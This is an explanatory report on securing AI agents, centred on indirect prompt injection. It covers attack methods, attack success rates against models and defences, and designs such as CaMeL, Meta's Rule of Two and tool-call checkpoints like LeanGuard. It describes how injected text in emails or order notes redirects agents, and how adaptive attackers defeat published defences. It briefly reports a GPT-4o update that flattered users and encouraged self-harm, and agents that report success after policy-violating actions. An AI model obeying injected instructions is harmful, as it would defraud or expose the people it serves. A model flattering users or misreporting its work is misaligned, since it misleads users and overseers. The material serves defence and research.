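Restricted access also makes the developer's safety claims harder to verify. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside reviewers a near-final version of the model to examine other dangers. According to the review, an independent assessment was especially important because Anthropic's conclusion relied largely on subjective evidence. The company has since given outside evaluators, including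 METR and SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models. This should help, but a few evaluators can't replace a whole research community.

The objection about power is harder to answer. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and a rejected applicant can only reapply to the same company. Anthropic also competes with some of the firms it vets. Its code scanner, Claude Security, runs on Mythos 5.2. A security firm needs Anthropic's approval for each product it wants to sell that is built on the same model, and it can't yet offer one that lets customers prompt the model.

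Governments also influence who gets access. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the June order that cut off foreign nationals came from the US Commerce Department. The article also cites reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the National Security Agency with offensive cyber operations. A foreign company that relies on Mythos for its defence has reason to worry about both.

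Defenders of tiered access can point out that the alternatives are giving everyone the unrestricted model or keeping it inside the company, which would concentrate power even more. That argument supports having tiers, but it doesn't justify letting only the vendor hear appeals. An outside body could review rejected applications without weakening any safeguard.

### Weights that anyone can download

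Open-weight models avoid all of these complaints. Users keep their own data and need no approval, and no vendor can cut them off. For the same reasons, the developer has no accounts to verify and no traffic to monitor, so account-based guardrails don't work on these models.

A developer also can't recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored an earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would have kept working.

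The time gained from access controls therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail the restricted ones. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis to estimate the gap in overall ability. He placed the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

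The estimates of three and six months may differ because of the subject as well as the method. Raschka also compared open models with closed ones that the public can use, so the lag behind models that companies have held back is probably longer. But Mythos 5, which Anthropic limited to vetted users, lost much of its lead within six months, when Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it in AISI's hacking tests.

A lead of a few months helps defenders more in some fields than in others. Defenders with early access to Mythos can find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have a comparable model, and the fixes last. In biology, vaccines and treatments usually take much longer to develop and distribute than a software patch. Vetting biologists still reduces the number of people who could misuse the model today, but the delay gives society less lasting protection.

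### The November 2026 release pause

A provider that doubts its classifiers can also withhold a model from the public. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

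CyberScoop's report conflates the release pause with Anthropic's separate decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The release pause depends on the classifiers and has no fixed end date.

Amodei's announcement came three weeks after the launch of Fable 5.2. Anthropic evidently considered its filters adequate for that model but not for stronger ones, so its classifiers have improved more slowly than its models since June. The pause applies to general release, so Anthropic can apparently still offer a new model to vetted customers first, as it did with Mythos Preview. The company also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

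Holding back a model works only while nobody else releases an equivalent. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best one available to the public. If that gap holds, by early March 2027 anyone will be able to download a model roughly as capable as the best one the public could use when Amodei announced the pause.

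## Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Vetting customers does not protect their agents from text written by strangers. A vetted accountant who makes an honest request can still lose money if their agent obeys instructions hidden in an invoice. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of this attack, which they called indirect prompt injection.

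Greshake and colleagues showed that the attack worked on Bing's GPT-4 chatbot. When a user opened the chatbot beside a web page, hidden text on the page could redirect it. Attackers can also plant text in emails, shared code, images, or pages that they push up the search rankings. A short injection can make the model fetch a longer one. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may save the injection and follow it again later. An email assistant could pass it on to other people's assistants, like a computer worm.

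### One stream of text

The harness gives the model its standing instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as a single sequence of tokens. Developers insert markers to show where each message begins, but the model learns how to treat them only through training. Nothing in the network stops a sentence in an email from influencing the next action as strongly as a sentence from the user.

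Older software had a similar problem. If a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types as a name, a visitor can type part of a command instead and have the database run it. This is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands. Programmers prevent it by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never runs the data as a command.

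David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing the two gives people false hope. Databases already treated commands and data differently, so programmers could enforce that separation, but a language model only predicts the next token. He prefers to compare it to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable".

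An agent can't ignore every outside instruction. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a tool's documentation has to change how the agent behaves, or the agent couldn't use the tool. A coding agent should likewise follow the setup steps in a project's files, and a user may tell an AI office assistant to do whatever a colleague asks in an email. A defence therefore has to specify which outside text the agent may act on, and for what purpose.

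### Training the model to rank its sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposes that models prioritize instructions by source, with the developer's standing instructions first, the user's messages second, and text from tools and web pages last. The researchers generated examples to train GPT-3.5 to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones, and to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instructions when the two conflicted. This made the model more resistant to attacks, including some kinds that the researchers had left out of the training.

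OpenAI later built the idea into its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Under the spec, instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool results have no authority unless someone higher in the ranking grants it.

Meta's SecAlign models learn something similar through preference training. Each example contains a user's task and data with an injected instruction. The preferred response does the user's task, and the rejected response follows the injected instruction.

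This kind of training protects the agent whatever tools it has and barely adds to the cost of running it. But the ranking is a learned habit, and an attacker can search for text that breaks it.

### Looking for suspicious text

A second defence screens what the agent reads. The simplest filter blocks phrases that are common in known attacks. David C warns against relying on such lists, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Trained detectors do better. In many of its products, Anthropic runs probes that inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. Claude Code's auto mode adds a classifier that approves or blocks the agent's commands, so an attack has to get past checks on both incoming text and outgoing actions.

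The harness can also make outside text easier for the model to recognise. In 2024, Microsoft researchers proposed "spotlighting", a set of methods that includes inserting an unusual character between the words of a retrieved document. In their tests, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50 percent to under 2 percent.

Those attacks were not designed to beat spotlighting. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. The 12 included spotlighting, a SecAlign model and several detectors. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

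Some harmful text also contains no instruction for a detector to find. For example, a fraudster could send the office assistant a convincing invoice in the printing firm's name with the wrong account number. Only someone who knows the firm's real account could tell that the invoice is false.

### How often attacks succeed in 2026

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a public prompt injection competition with several AI developers and the UK and US government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specific harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. In one, the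 attacker had to get an email assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary of urgent mail.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3 percent of attempts, and at least once against every model, including Meta's SecAlign-70B. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates stayed roughly constant through the competition, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all.

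The attackers could read the whole conversation up to the point of injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know this much. But each attack had only one turn to work, whereas someone who exchanges emails with an agent can adapt to its replies.

Gray Swan built a benchmark from the most widely successful attacks. Anthropic's September card gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts, across 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

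| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from a developer other than Anthropic, had an attack success rate of 9.2 percent after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent. Anthropic's models ran without their injection probes, so the company's lead probably comes from training. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when operating a computer through its screen, with a rate of 4.1 percent after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3 percent for coding and zero for tool use.

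These figures depend heavily on the set of attacks. The Decoder reported 2.0 percent for Opus 5 after 15 attempts when the model launched in July. By September, Gray Swan had refreshed the benchmark, Anthropic's results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the same model's rate had risen to 4.8 percent. Anthropic had also begun to count answers from fallback models, but found they made little difference on this benchmark.

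A fixed set of attacks can't show what happens when an attacker adapts to a model, so Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Shade trains on 40 coding scenarios and then makes 200 attempts at each one. In September, Anthropic reported results for the existing version of Shade and a stronger one trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting.

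| Model | Older attacker | Older attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 2.1% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 2.4% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.7 percent of the time with the weaker attacker and 90.9 percent with the stronger one. The probes helped a lot, but the stronger attacker still broke Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong because it trains on the same scenarios used in the test, which is a fair reason not to treat 56.9 percent as a forecast. Still, Opus 5 itself did not change between the two results, so a low attack success rate may reflect a weak attacker more than a strong defence.

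The results for Fable also show one guardrail weakening another. The cybersecurity classifier diverts some requests to a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is more vulnerable to injection. All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is consistent with Anthropic's June card, which gives a rate of 0.45 percent for Mythos 5, effectively Fable 5 without the fallback, against what appears to be the same older attacker. The zero for Fable 5.1 may understate its vulnerability, though, because the classifier presumably diverted the attacks that looked most like hacking, and nobody knows how Fable 5.1 would have handled those.

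Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in browser tests with auto mode on, which covered 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. If the 1,100 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3 percent. Testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the attacks weren't adapted to auto mode.

### From one attempt to thousands of pages

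An agent that reads the web all day gives attackers many attempts. Suppose that an office assistant reads 5,000 outside emails and pages a month and that one in 500 contains an injection (both figures are invented). It then meets 120 injections a year. If each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹²⁰ ≈ 11 percent.

If an assistant encounters 120 injections a year and each has a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding, the lowest rate in the competition, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 45 percent. A company with 50 such assistants would encounter 6,000 injections a year and could expect about six to succeed even if the rate were 0.1 percent. That might be tolerable if the assistants only wrote summaries, but not if they could make payments.

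Attackers can also spread one attack widely at almost no cost. Anthropic notes that a single email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises those inboxes. An attacker who can buy access to the same product can also test hundreds of versions privately and send the one that worked. The risk therefore depends on the success rate of the best attack the attacker can find, which may be far higher than the average success rate on a benchmark.

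In practice, attack attempts aren't independent. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, when it operated a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the reported success rate over 200 attempts was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. Evidently, every attack failed in some scenarios, while in others one succeeded quickly. A business can't easily tell in advance which kind of scenario its own agent will face.

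David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right, and repeated failures leave traces. Logging helps against someone who experiments on the victim's own agent, but not against someone who has practised elsewhere.

### Whether the model can ever be enough

David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way programmers can prevent SQL injection. He advises organisations to reduce its likelihood and the damage it can do, and not to use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

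Developers mostly respond by citing falling attack rates. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code at Anthropic, describing Opus 5 as "our least prompt injectable model yet". Anthropic adds that its harshest tests give attackers knowledge and repeated attempts that real attackers would rarely have, and that its products use probes and checks on actions in addition to what the model has learned.

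Both sides can be right. Training has made successful attacks much rarer on the tests that existed when each model came out, which helps anyone whose agent reads ordinary web pages. But the sceptics want a guarantee, and no attack rate measured so far amounts to one. Cherny's remark dates from July, less than two months before the stronger version of Shade got past Opus 5 in nine attempts out of ten. For an action as hard to reverse as a bank transfer, the sceptics' standard seems better.

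### Paying an invoice through CaMeL

The third kind of defence is to assume that an injection will sometimes fool the model, and to design the software to limit the harm. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger an action with harmful consequences.

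CaMeL is the best-known system of this kind. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, to use two models. One plans and never reads untrusted text, and the other, which is quarantined, reads untrusted text but can't use tools.

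Suppose that the user again asks the office assistant to pay the printing firm's invoice if it matches the order. A fraudster has got into the firm's mailbox and sent the invoice with a different bank account. The planning model sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. From these it writes a short program, something like this:

```
email   = find_email("invoice from the printing firm")
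invoice = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account number", email)
order   = read_order("printing firm")
if invoice.amount == order.amount:
    pay(account = invoice.account, amount = invoice.amount)
```

An ordinary software interpreter runs the program line by line. At the second line, it gives the email to the quarantined model and requires an answer in a fixed form, here an amount and an account number. If the email contained an instruction to forward confidential files, the quarantined model could not carry it out, because it has no tool for sending anything. The planning model never receives the email or even the account number, and refers to them only by the names in its program.

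But the quarantined model will still return the fraudster's account number, because that is the number on the invoice, and the program would then pay the fraudster. To prevent this, the interpreter labels every value with its source and passes the labels on whenever the program computes one value from others.

| Value | Origin on its label | May decide who gets paid? |
|---|---|---|
| "Printing firm" | User's request | Yes |
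| Amount on the invoice | Email from outside | No |
| Account number on the invoice | Email from outside | No |
| Account number in the supplier register | Company records | Yes |

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy for that tool. The company's policy for payments might require the account number to come from the user or the supplier register. The number in this program came from an outside email, so the interpreter stops the payment or asks the user to approve it. A convincing email doesn't change the result, because the check doesn't use the email's text.

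The same check would also stop a genuine invoice, since its account number has the same label. A better program looks up the printing firm in the supplier register and pays the account listed there. The email then affects only whether the assistant pays. At worst, the fraudster can trigger a payment of the correct amount to the real firm, perhaps too early or twice. The company must protect the register in the same way, because an assistant that could update supplier details from an email would let the fraudster change the account number there. If the firm changes banks, someone has to confirm the change by a means other than email, as careful accounts departments already do.

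CaMeL's labels also record who may read a value. If the order contained confidential prices, the policy for sending email could stop the assistant from including them in a message to an outsider.

### What the guarantee costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent does office tasks in settings such as email, banking and travel booking. AgentDojo originally had 97 tasks and 629 security tests, each of which combines a task with an injection. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, while an undefended agent completed 84 percent. In the median case, CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent, partly because the planning model has to write a program and correct its mistakes.

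A loss of seven percentage points is small for protection that doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, but the loss of flexibility may be greater than the average suggests. CaMeL does badly when the agent has to read something before it can know what to do, as when a user asks it to carry out the tasks listed in an email. The planning model can't be allowed to read the list, because that would remove the protection. Much of what people want from agents, including most research on the web, requires the agent to read before it can plan.

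The guarantee also covers only what the policies forbid. An injection can still make the quarantined model write a misleading summary, and a user who acts on it causes the harm the attacker wanted. Someone also has to write a policy for every tool, and if a policy requires approval too often, users will get into the habit of clicking yes.

Other systems add labels of origin to an ordinary agent without splitting the model in two. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, record which messages and tool results may have influenced each action. Their main example blocks an action if all three of these conditions hold:

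sends data outside **and** depends on untrusted text **and** depends on secret data.

The labels spread from step to step. If the agent reads a stranger's document and then a confidential file, an email it writes afterwards depends on both, and the software blocks the email from leaving the company. On AgentDojo, the system stopped about as many attacks as earlier methods of tracking information and completed substantially more tasks.

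An ordinary agent reads everything in a single context, so software outside the model can't easily tell which earlier text affected a given action. It is safest to assume that all of it did. Once the agent reads an email from a stranger, every later action counts as untrusted, and a strict policy can block much harmless work. CaMeL can be more precise because its program shows where each value goes.

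### Simpler designs and Meta's Rule of Two

Many businesses don't need a general-purpose assistant, and a narrower agent is easier to protect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, each of which limits what the agent can do. The table shows how they apply to office work.

| Design | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, but the agent can't use what it finds |
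| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as whether it is an invoice | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual model | A planning model handles outside text only by name, and a quarantined model reads it | Falsify a value that the planning model uses |
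| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a whole program in advance | Falsify a value in the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt once the model has chosen an action | Still act through the results; the design mainly guards against injections in the prompt |

CaMeL uses the design in the fifth row and adds the labels and policies. Without them, writing a program in advance would not have protected the company in the invoice example, because the fraudster changed a value, not the plan. The first design suits a customer-service bot that only sends people to the right page. The third works for an assistant that gathers a month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. Instructions in a malicious file can get that file included in the email, but they can't make the assistant send anything else.

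Meta's Agents Rule of Two (October 2025) is easier to apply because it needs no special software. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within one session: it reads untrustworthy text, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or its actions should be checked in some other reliable way.

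The office assistant has all three when it pays an invoice. A company could remove the first by letting it read mail only from colleagues, the second by keeping it away from company files and accounts, or the third by letting it prepare payments but not send them. Each change makes the assistant less useful, but removing the third is probably the least disruptive.

The Rule of Two is looser than Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' principle. It permits an agent that reads strangers' text and changes things, as long as it can't access anything sensitive. Such an agent can't leak secrets, but an injection might still make it post abuse from the company's public account or delete useful work. David C recommends a stricter rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to what that person would have. An assistant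 reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do.

That rule would bar the assistant from paying the invoice once it had read the email, and the Rule of Two would require a person to check the payment. CaMeL could let the payment go through without a human check if the account came from the supplier register, but it requires labelling data and writing policies. A company that pays three invoices a week has little reason to do that work, because someone can look at each invoice. At several hundred a day, the people checking would soon stop reading closely, and the work starts to be worthwhile.

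## Rules that check each tool call

CaMeL checks each payment against a policy before making it, but it needs an agent built around two models. A company can add a similar check to an ordinary agent. The model proposes a tool call, a separate program checks the call against written rules, and the harness runs the call only if the program allows it.

### Between the proposal and the action

At minimum, the checkpoint receives the name of the tool and its arguments, such as an order number and an amount. Many rules also depend on the company's records, such as whether an order has arrived, or on earlier events in the session, such as whether the customer has logged in. The program should take these facts from the database and its own log, never from the conversation. The conversation can include a false claim that the customer has agreed, written by the model or by a stranger whose email the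 model has read, but such a claim doesn't change the log.

The program then allows the call, denies it, rewrites it into a permitted one, or escalates it to a person. After a denial, the program can end the task or send the model an error message so it can try something else.

Rules that check each tool call work even if an attacker has full control of the model's output, because the model can only propose actions and its stated reasons don't affect the check. Palumbo and colleagues give two conditions for this guarantee. Every relevant action must pass through the checkpoint, and the facts used in the check must be accurate. For example, a rule on the refund tool protects very little if the agent can also issue refunds through the payment company's website.

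### A rule for refunds

Suppose that an online shop gives its customer-service agent a refund tool. In simplified code, the rule for that tool might be:

```
before refund(order_number, amount, pay_to):
    order = shop_database.find(order_number)

    if order.customer != logged_in_customer:
        deny "This order belongs to another customer."
    if order.status != "delivered":
        deny "This order has not been delivered."
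    if pay_to != order.original_payment_method:
        deny "Refund the original payment method."
    if order.refunded_so_far + amount > order.price:
        deny "This would exceed the price of the order."
    if amount > 200:
        ask a member of staff
    otherwise:
        allow
```

A logged-in customer wants to return a $60 kettle, order 5531, which she bought with a card ending in 4417. The agent proposes `refund(5531, 60, "card 4417")`. The database shows that the order is hers and has arrived, that she paid with that card, and that the shop has refunded nothing. The amount is also below $200, so the program allows the call.

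Suppose that a note attached to the order contains an injected instruction to send refunds to a gift card, and the agent obeys it by proposing `refund(5531, 60, "gift card 9020")`. This call passes the first two tests but fails the third, so the program denies it without reading the note. The error message gives the model a chance to propose the right card.

The rule can still let both calls through if the agent sends the permitted call twice in quick succession, because the second call may arrive before the database records the first refund.

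### Fixed rules, rules for each task, and guard models

In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action instead, or have the model reconsider its plan.

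In tests, Wang and colleagues' rules intercepted more than 90 percent of unsafe code runs. For a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task, such as pouring water onto a laptop, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. However, Wang and colleagues had written the rules from the test's descriptions of each danger. The results therefore show that their rule language can express useful rules, but are little evidence of how well it would work against dangers that nobody has described. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the robot's rules from a tenth of the examples, the rules had a precision of 96 percent but a recall of only 71 percent.

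Fixed rules also have to permit everything that any task might need. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to draft a policy for each task, which lists the permitted calls, and software denies all others. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The agent then finds that the to-do list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the drafting model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack.

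The drafting model has now read outside text, so an injection could persuade it to add an email-sending tool as well. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare the old policy *P* with the new policy *P′*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* permits, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Narrowing the Slack tool to the user's own account passes this test, but adding any permission fails it and requires approval from a person or a preset rule. The agent can therefore handle tasks it discovers along the way, which CaMeL does badly, but its safety depends partly on who or what approves the additions.

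Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB, a similar benchmark. The researchers approved every addition automatically, to imitate a careless user, so refusing some might have lowered these rates further. Progent can't stop an attack that needs only permitted calls, such as a product page that tricks a shopping agent into choosing that product.

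FORGE, which Palumbo and colleagues first described in February 2026, uses rules to judge an action by the origin of the data behind it. It can also apply these rules across several agents, because it tracks what influenced each action from one agent to another.

The researchers tested this on a group of five agents that assess drug side effects. Each agent needed its own approval from a supervisor before querying the US database of drug labels. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were still correct with FORGE, but the average run took about eight seconds longer. In AgentDojo, FORGE's rules on origin reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1 to 0.9 percent, but they also reduced the share of tasks completed when there were no attacks from 83.7 to 62.5 percent.

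Code can't easily test some conditions, such as whether an email is insulting. Guard models can try to check these because they judge actions using natural language. *GuardAgent* (2024) describes a second agent that reads a safety request, plans a check, then writes and runs code for it. The agent's accuracy was over 98 percent on a test of access to medical records and over 83 percent on a test of web agents. *ShieldAgent* (2025) combines logical rules with a model that uses tools to decide whether each condition holds. An attacker who fools the guard model can still get a forbidden action through, even if the rest of the system is ordinary code.

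| Design | How it might stop the gift-card refund |
|---|---|
| AgentSpec | A refund triggers a check of the payment method, and a mismatch stops the agent or alerts the user |
| Progent | The policy for this task permits refunds only to the customer's card |
| FORGE | A rule rejects any payment destination that came from an untrusted note |
| GuardAgent, ShieldAgent | A model helps decide whether the refund complies with the shop's policy |

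A newer system, JevAct, uses both kinds of check. Ordinary code tests facts in the tool records, while a model answers fixed questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the action. *Think Before You Act* (2026) reports that JevAct helped all eight models tested on telephone support, raising the share of tasks they solved in all three attempts by 16.9 percentage points on average. Results for airline service were mixed. JevAct sends a suspicious change back for revision at most twice, then lets the next proposal through unchecked. This limit prevents endless loops, but an agent that keeps proposing a forbidden change can still make it.

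### LeanGuard

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, wrote their rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Their rules are of three kinds. A permit makes a class of action possible, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid rules an action out. LeanGuard allows a call only if

(at least one permit holds) **and** (every requirement holds) **and** (no forbid holds) **and** (no check produced an error).

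The last condition matters when data is missing. Without it, a rule that a recipient must not be on a blocklist would pass if the blocklist failed to load.

Rules can also depend on earlier actions, such as requiring an agent to look up an order's status before changing it. A customer's confirmation counts only once, and only for the exact action shown on the screen. LeanGuard also reserves an action in its log before running it, which would prevent double refunds.

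The researchers proved that the program's verdict always matches a separate mathematical definition of the rules. The proof rules out a class of programming errors. It does not show that the rules capture what the company wanted, since a language model drafted them from a written policy and people corrected the draft by hand.

The tests of LeanGuard used τ²-bench (tau-squared-bench), in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. Five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters attempted 278 tasks each. Without a guard, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With LeanGuard they executed none, because by design it runs only the calls that it allows. Its effect on the agents' useful work was less predictable.

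| Tasks completed | No guard | Denial without explanation | Denial with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Phone company | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

When LeanGuard explained each blocked call by returning the broken rule and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange", the overall score fell by 1.8 points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21). When it denied calls without explanation, the score fell by a statistically significant 3.8 points (*p* = 0.007). Explanations reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719 because agents repeated themselves less. Scores on the shop tasks fell with or without explanations, possibly in part because LeanGuard allowed only one change to each order, which was stricter than the benchmark's own policy.

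LeanGuard can also search for a permitted version of a denied call. Of 252 denials caused by a wrong argument, it found and proved a correction for 88, usually within a few milliseconds. In 64 of the 88, the correction was to refund the original payment method, as in the kettle example. The researchers ran this search on recorded denials, so nobody yet knows how much it would help a working agent.

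On a second benchmark, DTap, LeanGuard cut the success rate of harmful requests made directly to the agent from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, and that of injections hidden in other material from 22.3 to 3.8 percent. But the agents had permission only to read data, so the share of harmless tasks they completed also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. The phone-company tasks are a fairer test because the harmless ones rarely involve changing anything. On those tasks, agents completed about 75 percent of harmless tasks with or without the guard, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent. In all 289 attacks that still succeeded across the benchmark, LeanGuard had allowed no call that changed anything, and the harm was in the agent's reply, for example a false bill amount.

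### How a denial can save a task

Adding checks can increase the number of tasks that an agent completes. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (July 2026) added four simple checks to an agent running GPT-4o mini, an old small OpenAI model, and tested it on τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks. Its success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 percent.

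The reason is that the airline's tools accept any well-formed request. If the agent cancels a ticket that the policy makes non-refundable, the tool cancels it without an error, and the agent may report success. In 78 percent of the failures, the final database was wrong although no tool had raised an error. A check that denies the cancellation leaves the database intact and signals to the agent that something is wrong. The success rate rose by 19.2 points on the 26 tasks where a check denied something. On the other tasks it rose by 5 points, which could be due to chance.

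The checks were especially useful when a customer gave false details to get a cancellation. With them, the agents handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts, compared with at most one in 16 without them. The rule used the booking record, so the false details did not affect the result of the check.

The shop's tools already reject many forbidden requests, so extra checks there have less to catch but can still block good calls, which may explain some of LeanGuard's losses. Palumbo and colleagues found a similar difference with three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FORGE raised the models' average success rate from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on the airline tasks but only from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on the shop tasks. A company should therefore look first for tools that carry out forbidden requests.

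### Which policies a checkpoint can enforce

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that only watches a program and stops it can enforce nothing beyond "safety properties". The term has a technical meaning. A policy is a safety property if every violation happens at some definite point, after which no later action can repair it. If *x* is an endless sequence of actions, the definition is

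*x* violates the policy ⇒ for some *n*, every sequence that begins with the first *n* actions of *x* also violates it.

Ray extends this result to agents' tool calls. A checkpoint can block every violation without interfering with compliant agents if and only if the policy is a safety property and a program can decide, before each action, whether the sequence of actions would still be acceptable. Allowing the checkpoint to rewrite calls does not make more policies enforceable.

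A checkpoint can enforce a limit of $500 a day to any recipient, because the violation occurs at the transfer that exceeds the limit. It can't enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The confirmation could always still come, so the rule is never definitely broken. If the checkpoint allows the payment, it can't guarantee a confirmation, and if it blocks the payment, it obstructs agents that would have confirmed. The company could instead enforce a rule that the confirmation must come before the payment.

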